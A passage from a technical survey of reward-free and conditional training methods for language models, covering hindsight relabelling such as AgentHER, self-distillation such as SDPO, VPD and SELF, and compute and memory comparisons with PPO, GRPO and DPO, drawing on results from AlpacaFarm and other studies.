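3. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reads the summary, writes a task that would make the run a success, and rates its confidence from 0 to 1. The task should sound like a real request and be about as complex as the original.
4. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from another developer, compares the proposed task with the whole run and gives its own rating. Both ratings should reach 0.5, and the first model gets up to three tries.
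5. The fine-tuned model learns to produce the run when its prompt contains the new task.

A fallback also admits some tasks that did not pass both judges, if the first model was at least fairly confident.

In one example, the original task was to find which of the user's open issues on a software project had not been updated for 30 days. The model found 11 open issues, applied a date filter and reported that there were no old ones. The new task was to list all the user's open issues with their labels and dates.

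This example, which Ding presents as a success, also shows how the judges can make mistakes. The filter classed 8 of the 11 issues as recent, so the other 3 were probably the old ones the user wanted. The run's closing message mentions 8 issues and lists none of them, so it doesn't properly complete the new task either. The judges nevertheless accepted the pair with ratings of 0.86 and 0.91, because the 11 issues had appeared during the run.

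AgentHER adds a DPO loss to the supervised training. The preferred example is the run paired with the new task, and the rejected one is the same run paired with the original task. DPO normally compares two outputs for one prompt. Here the prompts differ, so the $Z(x)$ terms don't cancel, and the loss no longer fits a reward in the usual way. It works more like HIR's contrastive term, teaching the model to connect the run with the right task. The DPO loss seems to help, since removing it lowered the success rate in one test from 26.5% to 24.0%.

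### What the new tasks added

The main tests used WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, and ToolBench, which requires calls to online services. GPT-3.5-turbo, chosen because it was weak, produced 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs on 612 WebArena tasks. AgentHER accepted new tasks for 2,144 of the failures. Ding kept the remaining 200 WebArena tasks for testing. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by two of the four models:

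| Training | GPT-4o, WebArena | Qwen2.5-7B, WebArena | GPT-4o, ToolBench | Qwen2.5-7B, ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 8.2 | 53.2 | 44.6 |
| Failed runs with their original tasks | 18.0 | 13.9 | 61.4 | 54.8 |
| Failed runs marked as failures | 18.6 | 14.5 | 62.1 | 55.6 |
| Successful runs only | 22.3 | 17.8 | 67.8 | 61.2 |
| Routines extracted from successful runs | 25.6 | 22.4 | 72.4 | 66.4 |
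| AgentHER | 29.9 | 26.5 | 75.4 | 72.6 |

AgentHER beat training on successful runs alone by 7.6 to 11.4 points across the four models. The method in the third row is close to conditional fine-tuning with a single label, a sentence stating that the attempt failed. Adding this label raised scores by less than a point over training on the same failures without it. A model trained with AgentHER only on WebArena runs also did better on ToolBench than one trained on successful WebArena runs (66.6% against 57.1%), so some of what it learned was not specific to WebArena's websites.

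Most of the gain, but not all of it, came from matching each run to the right task. In an ablation with Qwen2.5-7B, Ding paired the runs with random prompts, and the model still completed 20.4% of the WebArena tasks, 2.6 points more than with successful runs alone. Perhaps a model can learn how to operate the websites from almost any run. Matching the tasks to the runs added the other 6.1 points.

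The scores varied by less than half a point between training runs, but this understates the uncertainty. With 200 test tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives a score of about 25% a standard error of about 3 points. The lead over training on successes is therefore fairly secure, especially as it appears on both benchmarks, but the lead of about 4 points over extracted routines on WebArena is less certain.

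Three people with training in language technology checked a sample of the new tasks. They rated 97.1% of the tasks that AgentHER accepted on WebArena as valid, compared with 94.1% when it used only one judge. These rates correspond to about 4 invalid tasks out of 137 and 10 out of 169, so they are only weak evidence that the second judge helps. However, 38.7% of the tasks that the filter rejected were also valid.

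Relabelling the 3,000 runs took 26 minutes and cost $2.98. The paper reports a total of $7.18, including training the 7-billion-parameter model, but this seems too low. At its stated price of $1.05 per GPU-hour, 4.4 hours on eight GPUs would cost about $37, which is still cheap.

Further rounds of relabelling added little. The first round raised the smaller Qwen model to 26.5%, and relabelling its new failures raised it to 27.9% in the second round and 28.2% in the third. The share of failures that received a new task fell from 71.5% to 66.0%. Ding suggests that a more capable model's remaining failures are harder cases, which are more difficult to relabel.

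### Easier tasks and invented ones

In both of the examples Ding describes in detail, the new task drops what made the original hard. One user wanted a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with vegan menus and late Sunday opening. The agent found a well-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu, so the new task is to find the best-rated one, with no requirement for a star or late opening. A model can learn how to search from this example, but not what to do when nothing meets all the conditions, which is when a user most needs an honest answer.

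The method creates this bias because the new tasks describe what a weak agent managed to do. The instruction to match the original's complexity may reduce it, but the human reviewers only checked whether the run completed the new task. However, AgentHER's new tasks covered 14 of 18 types of request, compared with 11 for the successful runs. The tests also used original benchmark tasks, so practice on easier tasks evidently helped with those.

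Yang and colleagues argue that relabelling goals moves training away from the tasks people care about. Their planner for simulated household chores instead keeps the original task and completes the failed attempt. For example, an agent told to wash a pan and put it away leaves the tap running and the pan by the coffee machine. A language model then adds steps to turn off the tap, pick up the pan and put it on the dining table. The extended attempts show how to recover from mistakes, and they later serve as examples in the planner's prompt.

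This planner completed 25.5% of tasks in one test set and 18.8% in another, 60% and 39% more than an earlier baseline. But it also searched through possible plans and used a separate model to infer hidden details of the task, so these results don't isolate the effect of the completed attempts. A language model wrote the added steps, so they might not work in practice, whereas the agent actually took every step in an AgentHER example.

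In some tasks, a program can calculate the new goal from the model's output, so relabelling needs no model judge. Suppose the model has to make 106 from the numbers 4, 6 and 25, and it writes $25 \times 4 - 6 = 94$. This correctly solves the same puzzle with a target of 94, which is no easier. Reinforcement learning can then use the new puzzle as an extra training problem. Few reasoning tasks can be relabelled this easily. A failed proof usually doesn't prove anything else of interest, and a wrong answer to a word problem is rarely the right answer to a question someone would ask.

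A relabelling program can also leave some attempts labelled as failures. Eysenbach and colleagues found that doing this hurt performance when data was scarce but improved it when data was plentiful. Relabelling every attempt gives the policy more examples but can teach it the wrong behaviour.

### Relabelled tasks alongside a reward

AgentHER uses no reward from the environment beyond knowing which runs failed, although the judges' ratings decide which new tasks it keeps. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* keeps the reward and adds relabelling to GRPO. The policies in this work control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. When fewer than 80% of the attempts in a group succeed, training goes as follows:

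1. A vision-language model, which can interpret video, watches one failed attempt and writes an instruction for what the robot did. It receives a list of the objects in the scene and can answer "Nothing" if the robot never touched any of them.
2. The same model judges every attempt in the group against this new instruction and gives a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure or 0.5 if it is unsure.
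3. GRPO calculates advantages from these rewards. The resulting update joins the normal update for the original instruction.

If the robot is told to put a green container in the bowl but puts tape in instead, it can learn from this how to put things in bowls, while the original reward keeps training focused on the container.

The robot produced its actions in response to the original instruction, so the update has to correct for the switch to the relabelled one. An exact correction takes the ratio of the action's probabilities under the two instructions at each step and multiplies these ratios over all the steps so far. The median ratio for a single step was 0.94, but the median product was about $2 \times 10^{-12}$. The researchers therefore correct for each step separately, which introduces some bias but makes training much more stable. Imitation methods such as AgentHER make no such correction,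 so the pooling problem can affect them.

In simulation, the method matched GRPO's final performance after about 6 training steps instead of 30. On a physical robot, it raised success at putting the green container in the bowl from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, while GRPO reached 22%. The robot experiment covered only this task, but the simulations covered 40 tasks and several models.

In another simulated task, closing a microwave, the policy never succeeded at first, and training with GRPO alone did not improve it. With relabelling, success eventually reached 94%. When the researchers shuffled the new instructions between groups and changed nothing else, success was 0%. Correct instructions were therefore essential in this task, whereas AgentHER kept part of its gain even with random prompts.

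The researchers also adapted HIR to one of the simulated task sets, keeping its contrastive loss but giving no reward for the original instruction. After 20 training steps, it succeeded in 1.5% of attempts, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for GRPO with relabelling. HIR was designed for text, and a rival team adapted it, so its exact score may not mean much. But the gap is large enough to suggest that imitating relabelled failures was a poor substitute for the reward on these tasks. AgentHER had an easier starting point because it could also imitate hundreds of successful runs.

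## Using the model that has seen the feedback as a teacher

A model trained with HIR, Quark or FCP needs its condition in the prompt every time people use it. In 2026, several groups began to use feedback only during training. They put it into the prompt of a second copy of the model, the self-teacher, and trained the ordinary copy, the student, to match the self-teacher's probabilities without seeing the feedback. The best-known version is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues released in January 2026. SDPO beat GRPO in its first tests, but later studies found that it can damage mathematical reasoning and helps agents only a little.

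Distillation trains a student model to match the output probabilities of a teacher model, which is usually larger. In 2022, Snell and colleagues proposed using the same model with extra text in its prompt as the teacher, so that the student learns to behave as if that text were in its own prompt.

### A remark as a correction

FCP and SDPO both put a judge's remark into a prompt along with the question, but they use the remark in opposite ways. Suppose someone asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model's function includes n, and the person replies, "Don't include n." FCP would pair this function with the remark, so the model would learn to write functions that include n when its prompt contains "Don't include n". SDPO's self-teacher treats the remark as a comment on an earlier attempt, so it gives a function that includes n a lower probability.

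Hübotter and colleagues describe the difference as whether feedback serves as a goal or as information about how an attempt fared against the goal. Relabelled examples therefore can't train the self-teacher, because they would teach it to repeat the mistake. SDPO relies instead on the model's existing ability to read a correction and act on it, but it doesn't require anyone to choose which praise to put in the prompt when people use the model.

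### One training step

A step of SDPO goes as follows:

1. The student samples a group of answers to a question, without any feedback in its prompt.
2. The environment or a judge returns feedback on each answer, such as an error message. If another answer in the group was correct, the program can add it as a sample solution.
3. The program builds the self-teacher's prompt from the question, the feedback and an instruction to solve the original question correctly. The self-teacher doesn't write a new answer. The program runs the student's original answer through it and records the probabilities it gives to the next token at each position.
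4. Training moves the student's probabilities at every position towards the self-teacher's.

With $f$ for the feedback, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{SDPO}} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})]\big)$$

The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ treats the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed numbers. Without it, training could also lower the loss by making the self-teacher ignore the feedback.

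This loss looks like imitation, but its gradient has the form of a policy gradient. At one position, let $p(v)$ be the student's probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ the self-teacher's. Then

$$\nabla \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)} = \sum_v \nabla p(v)\, \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)} + \sum_v \nabla p(v)$$

The last sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so it is zero. Since $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, a step that lowers the loss follows the gradient of each token's log-probability, weighted by $p(v)$ and by $\log (q(v)/p(v))$. The logarithm takes the place of the advantage:

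$$A^{\mathrm{GRPO}}_{i} = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G), \qquad A^{\mathrm{SDPO}}_{i,t}(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f_i, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

The version of GRPO here omits division by the standard deviation, as in the SDPO experiments. SDPO gives a separate advantage to every token the model could have written at each position, rather than one advantage to the whole answer.

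In the example, the student wrote `return list(range(1, n + 1))`. The table uses invented probabilities to compare the advantages. The GRPO column is for the case where this answer failed and one of the other three in its group succeeded.

| Token | Student's probability | Self-teacher's probability | SDPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | −0.25 |
| `+` after `n` | 0.95 | 0.10 | −2.25 | −0.25 |
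| Closing bracket after `n`, which the student didn't write | 0.04 | 0.85 | +3.06 | None |

GRPO discourages even the correct `return`. SDPO neither encourages nor discourages `return`, but it discourages the `+` and encourages the closing bracket, which would have stopped the range before n. SDPO can therefore learn from a failure what to do instead, even if no answer in the group was correct. When Hübotter and colleagues ran this example with Qwen3-8B, the self-teacher's probabilities also differed from the student's at only a few tokens.

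### Results against GRPO

The main test used 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6, a collection of recent contest problems. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO, which reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. The models seem to have trained on the same problems that measured their final accuracy, with half of the final tests visible during training. The comparison is fair because this applies to both methods, but it provides little evidence of how they would perform on new problems. Hübotter and colleagues point out that SDPO also beat Claude Sonnet 4 (40.5%), but this lead is hard to interpret because SDPO seems to have trained on the test problems.

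In an ablation of the feedback, SDPO reached 39.9% after 60 training steps with only error messages and test results, about where GRPO ended. It reached 42.6% with only correct answers from the same group, and 48.3% with both. Adding the student's failed attempt to the self-teacher's prompt lowered this to 44.5%, because the self-teacher then stayed too close to the attempt. A separate test averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token got the same one. This did worse than full SDPO but still better than GRPO, so both the feedback and the finer advantages seem to help.

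SDPO can also use an environment that returns only right or wrong. The feedback on a failed answer is then a correct answer from the same group. On four sets of science questions and a test of tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. The table gives the best accuracy within five hours of training, in per cent:

| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
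| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

GRPO scored higher than SDPO on biology with both models, on tool use with Olmo3, and on materials science with Qwen3-8B after one hour. Most of SDPO's average lead comes from chemistry with Olmo3, and without that result the lead is only about 1 point. Part of the chemistry gap came from using the same settings for all tasks. When Hübotter and colleagues chose the best settings for each model and task, GRPO's score on chemistry with Olmo3 rose from 56.7 to 67.7, while SDPO's stayed at 80.0.

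The self-teacher's advantage over a bare reward is clearest on very hard problems, where the reward gives no signal until the first success. The team trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each of nine programming problems that the model almost never solved. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for sampling repeatedly from the original model and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in a long conversation. At the start, even the self-teacher could hardly solve any of these problems, so its corrections can be useful before it knows the answer.

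### Stabilisers and model size

The student and the self-teacher share their weights, so every update to the student also changes its teacher. In the simplest version, training eventually diverged, and the best accuracy on the programming problems was 36.1%. Hübotter and colleagues tried three ways to slow the self-teacher down:

| Self-teacher | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Same weights as the student | 36.1 |
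| Frozen at the initial weights | 48.8 |
| Moving average of the student's weights | 49.3 |
| Mixture of the initial and current self-teachers' log-probabilities | 50.6 |

In the last two versions, the current model has a weight of 1% in each average or mixture. The team replaced the KL divergence in the loss with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that made training more stable. To save memory, it computed the loss over the student's 100 most likely tokens at each position and treated all the others as a single token.

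SDPO also needs a model that is good at using feedback. Its lead over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with size up to 8 billion parameters. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Using a weighted average of the SDPO and GRPO advantages helped the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 but slightly hurt the largest one. The trend suggests that SDPO may work well with stronger models, but the models tested were far smaller than the leading ones.

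### Revised answers and a trained teacher

One of the methods Song and colleagues published in February 2026 trains the model to give, on its first attempt, the second answer it wrote after reading the criticism. Each second answer is weighted by its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. If one in four first answers is correct and every second answer is, each second answer gets a weight of 0.75. GRPO would normally subtract the average reward of the second answers instead. Every weight would then be 0, and the model would learn nothing when the criticism had worked best.

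Unlike SDPO, this method needs a reward. It also learns from text that the student didn't write, and correcting for this exactly requires the same unstable product of ratios as with relabelled robot instructions. Song and colleagues found that dropping the correction worked better, because the resulting bias did less harm than the correction's noise. Hübotter and colleagues tried plain imitation of the self-teacher's successful answers and reached 42.7% on the programming problems, below SDPO's 48.8%. But this baseline had no reward weights and used only the initial self-teacher, so it doesn't show how SDPO compares with Song and colleagues' method.

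SDPO never trains its self-teacher to interpret feedback. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, argue that this limits progress, because the student catches up with the obvious corrections and the self-teacher has little left to add. Their method, variational policy distillation (VPD), alternates between two kinds of update on one shared network:

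1. The teacher update uses the implicit reward from DPO, $\beta \log (q(y \mid x, f) / \pi(y \mid x))$, where $q$ is the self-teacher and the current student is the reference policy. Training raises it for answers that passed the correctness check and lowers it for those that failed. It uses single answers instead of pairs, because each answer has its own feedback.
2. The student update is the same as in SDPO. There are five of these for each teacher update.

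The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the science results averaged over four subjects:

| Test | GRPO | SDPO | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen3-8B | 45.6 | 47.3 | 49.6 |
| Science, Qwen3-1.7B | 69.8 | 66.3 | 74.3 |
| Science, Qwen3-8B | 73.1 | 74.4 | 77.2 |
| Science, Olmo3-7B | 65.7 | 66.1 | 70.8 |

Training the self-teacher seems to help, although it makes the method depend on a correctness check. The table is also an outside test of SDPO, which looks weaker here than in the original paper. Its lead over GRPO on the programming problems shrinks from 7.6 points to 1.7, mainly because this team's GRPO scored higher. On science, SDPO is roughly level with GRPO for the two larger models and behind it for the smallest.

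### Lost doubt in mathematics

SDPO's answers to the science and tool-use questions were about a third as long as GRPO's, which Hübotter and colleagues regard as more efficient reasoning. In their example, a chemistry question with four options, GRPO's wrong answer has 5,549 tokens and contains "Wait" 25 times, while SDPO's correct answer has 764 tokens. But SDPO reaches its answer by calling the correct option a reasonable estimate, which may not be enough for a problem that needs a long calculation.

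Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that shorter answers in mathematics came with lower accuracy. They first measured how a reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, behaves when its prompt gives away more or less of the solution. They counted ten words that signal uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", in its answers to 100 problems:

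| Help in the prompt | Correct (%) | Average length (tokens) | Uncertainty words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A correct answer without its reasoning | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| A full solution with its reasoning | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A model that can see the solution has no reason to consider alternatives or check for mistakes. A student trained to imitate it learns the confident style without the knowledge behind it. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in view, its score on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. When they used 800 correct answers written without the solution, the score fell only to 51.0%. The answers written with the solution in view were also much shorter, so this experiment alone can't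 show whether the score dropped because they lacked expressions of doubt or because they left out working.

SDPO itself had a similar effect. With full solutions in the self-teacher's prompt, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. Leaving the reasoning out of the solutions made the drop smaller but didn't prevent it. SDPO also made Qwen3-8B less accurate on AIME 2024 than it was before training, both with and without its long-reasoning mode.

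Kim and colleagues attribute the better results in chemistry to the narrower range of problems. When the test questions closely resemble the training questions, the student can learn a short route to the answer and no longer needs to hesitate. Competition mathematics regularly includes unfamiliar problems, so noticing mistakes matters more. The explanation is plausible, but it applies best to SDPO with complete solutions in the self-teacher's prompt. These experiments did not test error messages, which reveal much less than complete solutions.

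Two other teams ran SDPO on mathematics. In the VPD experiments, its accuracy collapsed during training, and it fell to almost zero on a base model without instruction training. VPD delayed both collapses but finished behind GRPO. In the MulFeRL experiments, however, Li and colleagues trained a base model with SDPO and saw no collapse. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 30.2% to 38.8%, less than a point below GRPO's. SDPO therefore does not always harm accuracy, but none of these studies found it ahead of GRPO in mathematics.

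### Modest gains for agents

An agent gets feedback after every action, because a website or tool responds. The self-teacher can read this response and correct the action that led to it, even if no one ever says whether the task succeeded. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, tested this in October 2026 on simulated customer service for an online shop. They counted a task as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeded:

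| Training | Information used | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27.2 | 35.7 |
| SDPO | Responses to actions | 30.4 | 36.8 |
| SDPO | Responses, correct results and success labels | 22.5 | 30.6 |
| GRPO | Reward for success | 33.3 | 39.1 |
| SELF | Responses to actions | 38.7 | 43.2 |

SDPO's gain with the larger model is within the variation between runs. When given more information, SDPO performed worse than no training. This may have the same cause as the losses in mathematics, where the most revealing prompts did the most harm.

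SELF, the team's own method, adds one task to SDPO: the model also learns to predict how the environment will respond to its action. An ablation with the smaller model suggests why this helps. Without the prediction task, the self-teacher solved only 30.1% of the tasks even when it saw the feedback, so it had little to teach a student that started at 27.2%. With the task, the self-teacher reached 46.7% and the student 38.7%. Prediction without distillation lowered the success rate to 20.1%. Predicting the criticism also helped a model learn in the study by Song and colleagues, so the ability to anticipate feedback may be part of what plain SDPO lacks. However, the setting that produced the best self-teacher (49.1%) gave a student that solved only 36.5%, so a better self-teacher doesn't guarantee a better student.

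### A policy gradient without a reward model

Like conditional fine-tuning, SDPO puts the judge's words into a prompt, trains no separate reward model and can learn from an answer without turning the feedback into a number. But it doesn't relabel the student's answer as a correct response to a new prompt, and it doesn't train the student to imitate that answer. The update gives each token a positive or negative weight, as reinforcement learning does, and Hübotter and colleagues present SDPO as a reinforcement learning method. It is probably best seen as a relative of conditional fine-tuning, because it takes in feedback as FCP does but learns from it as GRPO does.

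SDPO is much like DPO under the three meanings of "reward-free". It has no separately trained scorer, but its loss contains an implicit reward, the logarithm of the self-teacher's probability for each token. In principle, it doesn't need a score to select the data, because error messages or remarks are enough. However, the experiments used a correctness check to select the sample solutions, and these solutions accounted for much of the gain on programming problems.

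The implicit reward measures agreement with the self-teacher, which isn't the same as success on the task. In *ADVISD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) formalise this difference for a small model that writes advice for a larger one, whose weights stay fixed. They split the SDPO-style update into two parts. One raises the expected score on the task, and the other comes from the self-teacher's mistakes about which tokens lead to a higher score. If a piece of advice makes no difference to the larger model, the first part is zero and the update comes entirely from those mistakes. Because the small model uses the same weights in every situation, such an update can also weaken useful advice elsewhere.

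The paper's remedy is to keep GRPO for every attempt and use the self-teacher only where the advice seems to affect what the larger model does. With Qwen3-8B as the adviser to Gemini and Claude models, this scored 4.2 to 6.4 points higher than GRPO alone on a test of tool use. It also scored 2.5 to 4.9 points higher across two benchmarks than a version that used the self-teacher equally often but at random places.

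## How much simpler the training is, and how good the results are

Conditional fine-tuning needs far less memory than RLHF with PPO, but hardly less than the versions of GRPO that developers have used since 2025. Its simplest form, a short run of supervised training on a fixed set of labelled outputs, is easy to run. But most of the good results came from more elaborate forms that keep sampling new outputs and sending them to a judge. In an independent test from 2023, the simplest form made the model worse.

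### What each method needs

| Method | Networks in memory | Sampling during training | Source of feedback | Loss | Main settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Policy, value network, reward model, reference policy | Constant | Reward model trained on comparisons | Clipped policy gradient with KL penalty | KL coefficient, clipping margin, value network, when to stop |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy, reward model, usually reference policy | Constant, a group per prompt | Reward model trained on comparisons | Clipped policy gradient, usually with KL penalty | Group size, clipping margin, KL coefficient |
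| GRPO with automatic checks | Policy, sometimes reference policy | Constant, a group per prompt | Program | Clipped policy gradient, often without KL penalty | Group size, clipping margin |
| DPO | Policy, reference policy | None | Fixed set of comparisons | Logistic loss on pairs | $\beta$, number of passes over the data |
| Filtered fine-tuning | Policy | Before training or between rounds | Any check or score | Cross-entropy on accepted outputs | Filter, samples per prompt, number of rounds |
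| Conditional fine-tuning | Policy; Quark adds a reference policy and a scorer | Before training or between rounds | Any judge, for every output | Cross-entropy on all outputs; HIR and Quark add other terms | Labels, condition at use, number of rounds |
| SDPO | Policy and a slowly changing self-teacher | Constant, a group per prompt | Error messages, remarks or correct answers from the group | Divergence from the self-teacher | Type of divergence, speed of the self-teacher's updates |

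Conditional fine-tuning and filtered fine-tuning use the fewest networks of the methods in the table, though GRPO with automatic checks can use as few. DPO is the only one that never needs new samples.

### Memory

A network in training takes up much more memory than a frozen one, because training also requires storing gradients and the optimiser's running averages. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates 18 bytes per parameter for a trained network and 2 for a frozen one. The table applies these estimates to a 7-billion-parameter policy, with the other networks assumed to be the same size. The totals for DPO, GRPO with a reference policy, and PPO come from the survey, and the others are calculated from the same per-parameter estimates.

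| Networks | Methods | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | Conditional or filtered fine-tuning, GRPO with automatic checks and no KL penalty | 126 |
| Trained policy, one frozen network | DPO, GRPO with automatic checks and a KL penalty, SDPO | 140 |
| Trained policy, two frozen networks | GRPO with a reward model and a KL penalty | 154 |
| Trained policy, two frozen networks, trained value network | RLHF with PPO | 280 |

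Going from PPO to conditional fine-tuning saves 154 GB of memory. Removing the value network saves 126 GB of this, and GRPO makes the same saving while keeping the reward. The reward model and the reference policy account for the other 28 GB. These estimates exclude the memory needed to generate text, which is a particular burden for GRPO, according to the survey, because it samples several outputs per prompt.

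Measurements roughly agree with the estimates. In *ESSAM* (2026), which compares training methods on seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, GRPO used between 30% and 54% less GPU memory than PPO. The paper's method used only about a tenth as much as GRPO, although it also learns from a reward. It uses evolution strategies, which test random changes to the weights and move towards those that earn a higher reward, so it doesn't need to store gradients. Low memory use is therefore no longer an advantage unique to training without a reward.

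In 2023, training on relabelled feedback was simpler than reinforcement learning with PPO, the baseline for both HIR and Chain of Hindsight. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) contains no experiments that update all of a model's weights with PPO, "due to its extreme cost", and instead trains small sets of added weights. Reward-based training has since dropped many of its components. Hübotter and colleagues note that language model training now typically omits value networks because of the computation they require, and their own GRPO baseline had no KL penalty.

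### Time

For a network with $P$ parameters and $T$ tokens of text, running the text through the network takes about $2PT$ operations, and a training update takes about $6PT$. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) uses this rule to count the operations in a PPO step, excluding text generation. The policy and the value network each need one pass and one update, for a total of $16PT$. Without the value network, the total is $8PT$. Supervised fine-tuning needs only the update, at $6PT$, which is only $2PT$ less than PPO without a value network.

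The same paper measured how much GPU time the value network takes. With a 4-billion-parameter model, 300 steps of PPO took 388 GPU-hours. Freezing the value network and also reading the rewards from it cut this by 28%, to 281 GPU-hours. *Unlocking the Critic* calls this method reward-free because it needs no new correctness labels, which is another meaning of the term. But training that value network had taken 939 GPU-hours, so it would take about nine runs to save that much time. That figure is somewhat too high, because the same training also produced the policy that every run started from.

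GRPO spends most of its training time generating text. *SetGRPO* (2026) reports that one step of ordinary GRPO takes 82 seconds, including 48 for generating answers and 18 for grading them. A conditional method that learns from new answers also has to generate and grade them, so replacing the policy gradient with cross-entropy could only speed up the other 16 seconds, about a fifth of the step. Conditional fine-tuning on a fixed dataset saves much more time because it generates the outputs once or uses existing ones.

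The only operation SDPO adds to GRPO is running each finished answer through the self-teacher. This is much faster than generating an answer, because the self-teacher can process all the tokens at once. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) measured the difference with Qwen3-8B on five tasks. In the first hour, a step took 71.0 seconds with GRPO and 85.9 with SDPO, which is 21% longer. GRPO then slowed down, probably because its answers are longer. The reported percentages imply that by ten hours a step took about 90 seconds with GRPO and 83 with SDPO.

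The overhead is smaller for agents, which spend much of their time waiting for tools and websites. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trained search agents with a related method. The self-teacher's pass took 5% to 6.5% of the time in each training step, while collecting the agents' attempts took 59%.

### The work that remains

Conditional fine-tuning removes the reward model but still needs a judgement of every output. This is a serious drawback when the judges are people, because a reward model saves them a lot of work. In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons. A reward model trained on those comparisons could score 200,000 new outputs during a full PPO run. Paying people to judge those outputs at the same rate of 30 cents each would have cost about $60,000.

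A single online round of FCP produces 8,192 answers that each need a new remark, which is nearly as many judgements as AlpacaFarm's entire set of comparisons. Luo and colleagues got these remarks from GPT-5-nano, while HIR used an answer key and Quark used trained classifiers. These loops seem impractical to run on a large scale with human judges. Chain of Hindsight avoids the problem by training on comparisons people have already made, but then the model can't learn from its own new outputs.

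Training on new outputs seems to matter a great deal, since FCP matched GRPO only after its online stage. Luo and colleagues built that stage with verl, the reinforcement learning library that Hübotter and colleagues used for SDPO and GRPO. So although an online conditional method has a simpler loss than GRPO, it still needs a system that alternates between generating text and updating the model.

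Tuning is easier in some cases. In *HelpSteer*, NVIDIA trained SteerLM with the same number of steps, batch size and learning rate as an ordinary supervised baseline. The PPO baseline also needed a clipping margin, a KL coefficient and a sampling temperature. PPO can be sensitive to such choices. Dubois and colleagues settled on a KL coefficient of 0.002 for simulated feedback and 0.02 for human feedback. They also had to stop PPO early, because its performance peaked after 40 to 80 of the 390 steps.

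The more elaborate methods are also sensitive to their settings. HIR performed badly on some tasks without its safeguards against overconfidence. When Dubois and colleagues tried Quark, even a small amount of its entropy term made the text much less fluent, so they removed the term. Hübotter and colleagues used different SDPO settings for science questions and programming problems. The divergence was different, and the self-teacher changed five times as fast on the science questions.

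Conditional fine-tuning also requires a decision about what to put in the prompt when people use the model. The choice is obvious with a single "good" token, but SteerLM requires a value for every rating, and FCP needs a praising remark for every question. In their tests, Luo and colleagues drew each remark at random from their pool. A poor choice can lower accuracy considerably, as happened with FCP when the remark mentioned superfluous code.

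### The AlpacaFarm test

AlpacaFarm is the most informative independent test of conditional fine-tuning for training a general assistant. Dubois and colleagues, at Stanford and the University of Toronto, first fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations. This model then answered 10,000 other prompts twice each, and simulated judges compared the two answers. The 13 judges were different combinations of an OpenAI model and a prompt. The team flipped a quarter of the verdicts to imitate the inconsistency of real people.

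PPO, expert iteration and Quark learned from a reward model trained on these comparisons, and also used another 20,000 prompts without feedback. DPO, binary reward conditioning and fine-tuning on preferred answers used the comparisons directly. The team tested every model on 805 instructions, and the table shows how often judges preferred each model's answer to one from Davinci003, an OpenAI model. For the human column, the team repeated the training with comparisons made by crowdworkers.

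| Method | Simulated judges (%) | Human judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| DPO | 46.8 | Not tested |
| Best of 1,024 answers according to the reward model | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration: fine-tuning on the best of 16 answers | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Supervised starting model | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answer of each pair | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Quark, best quantile only | 35.6 | Not tested |
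| Binary reward conditioning | 32.4 | Not tested |

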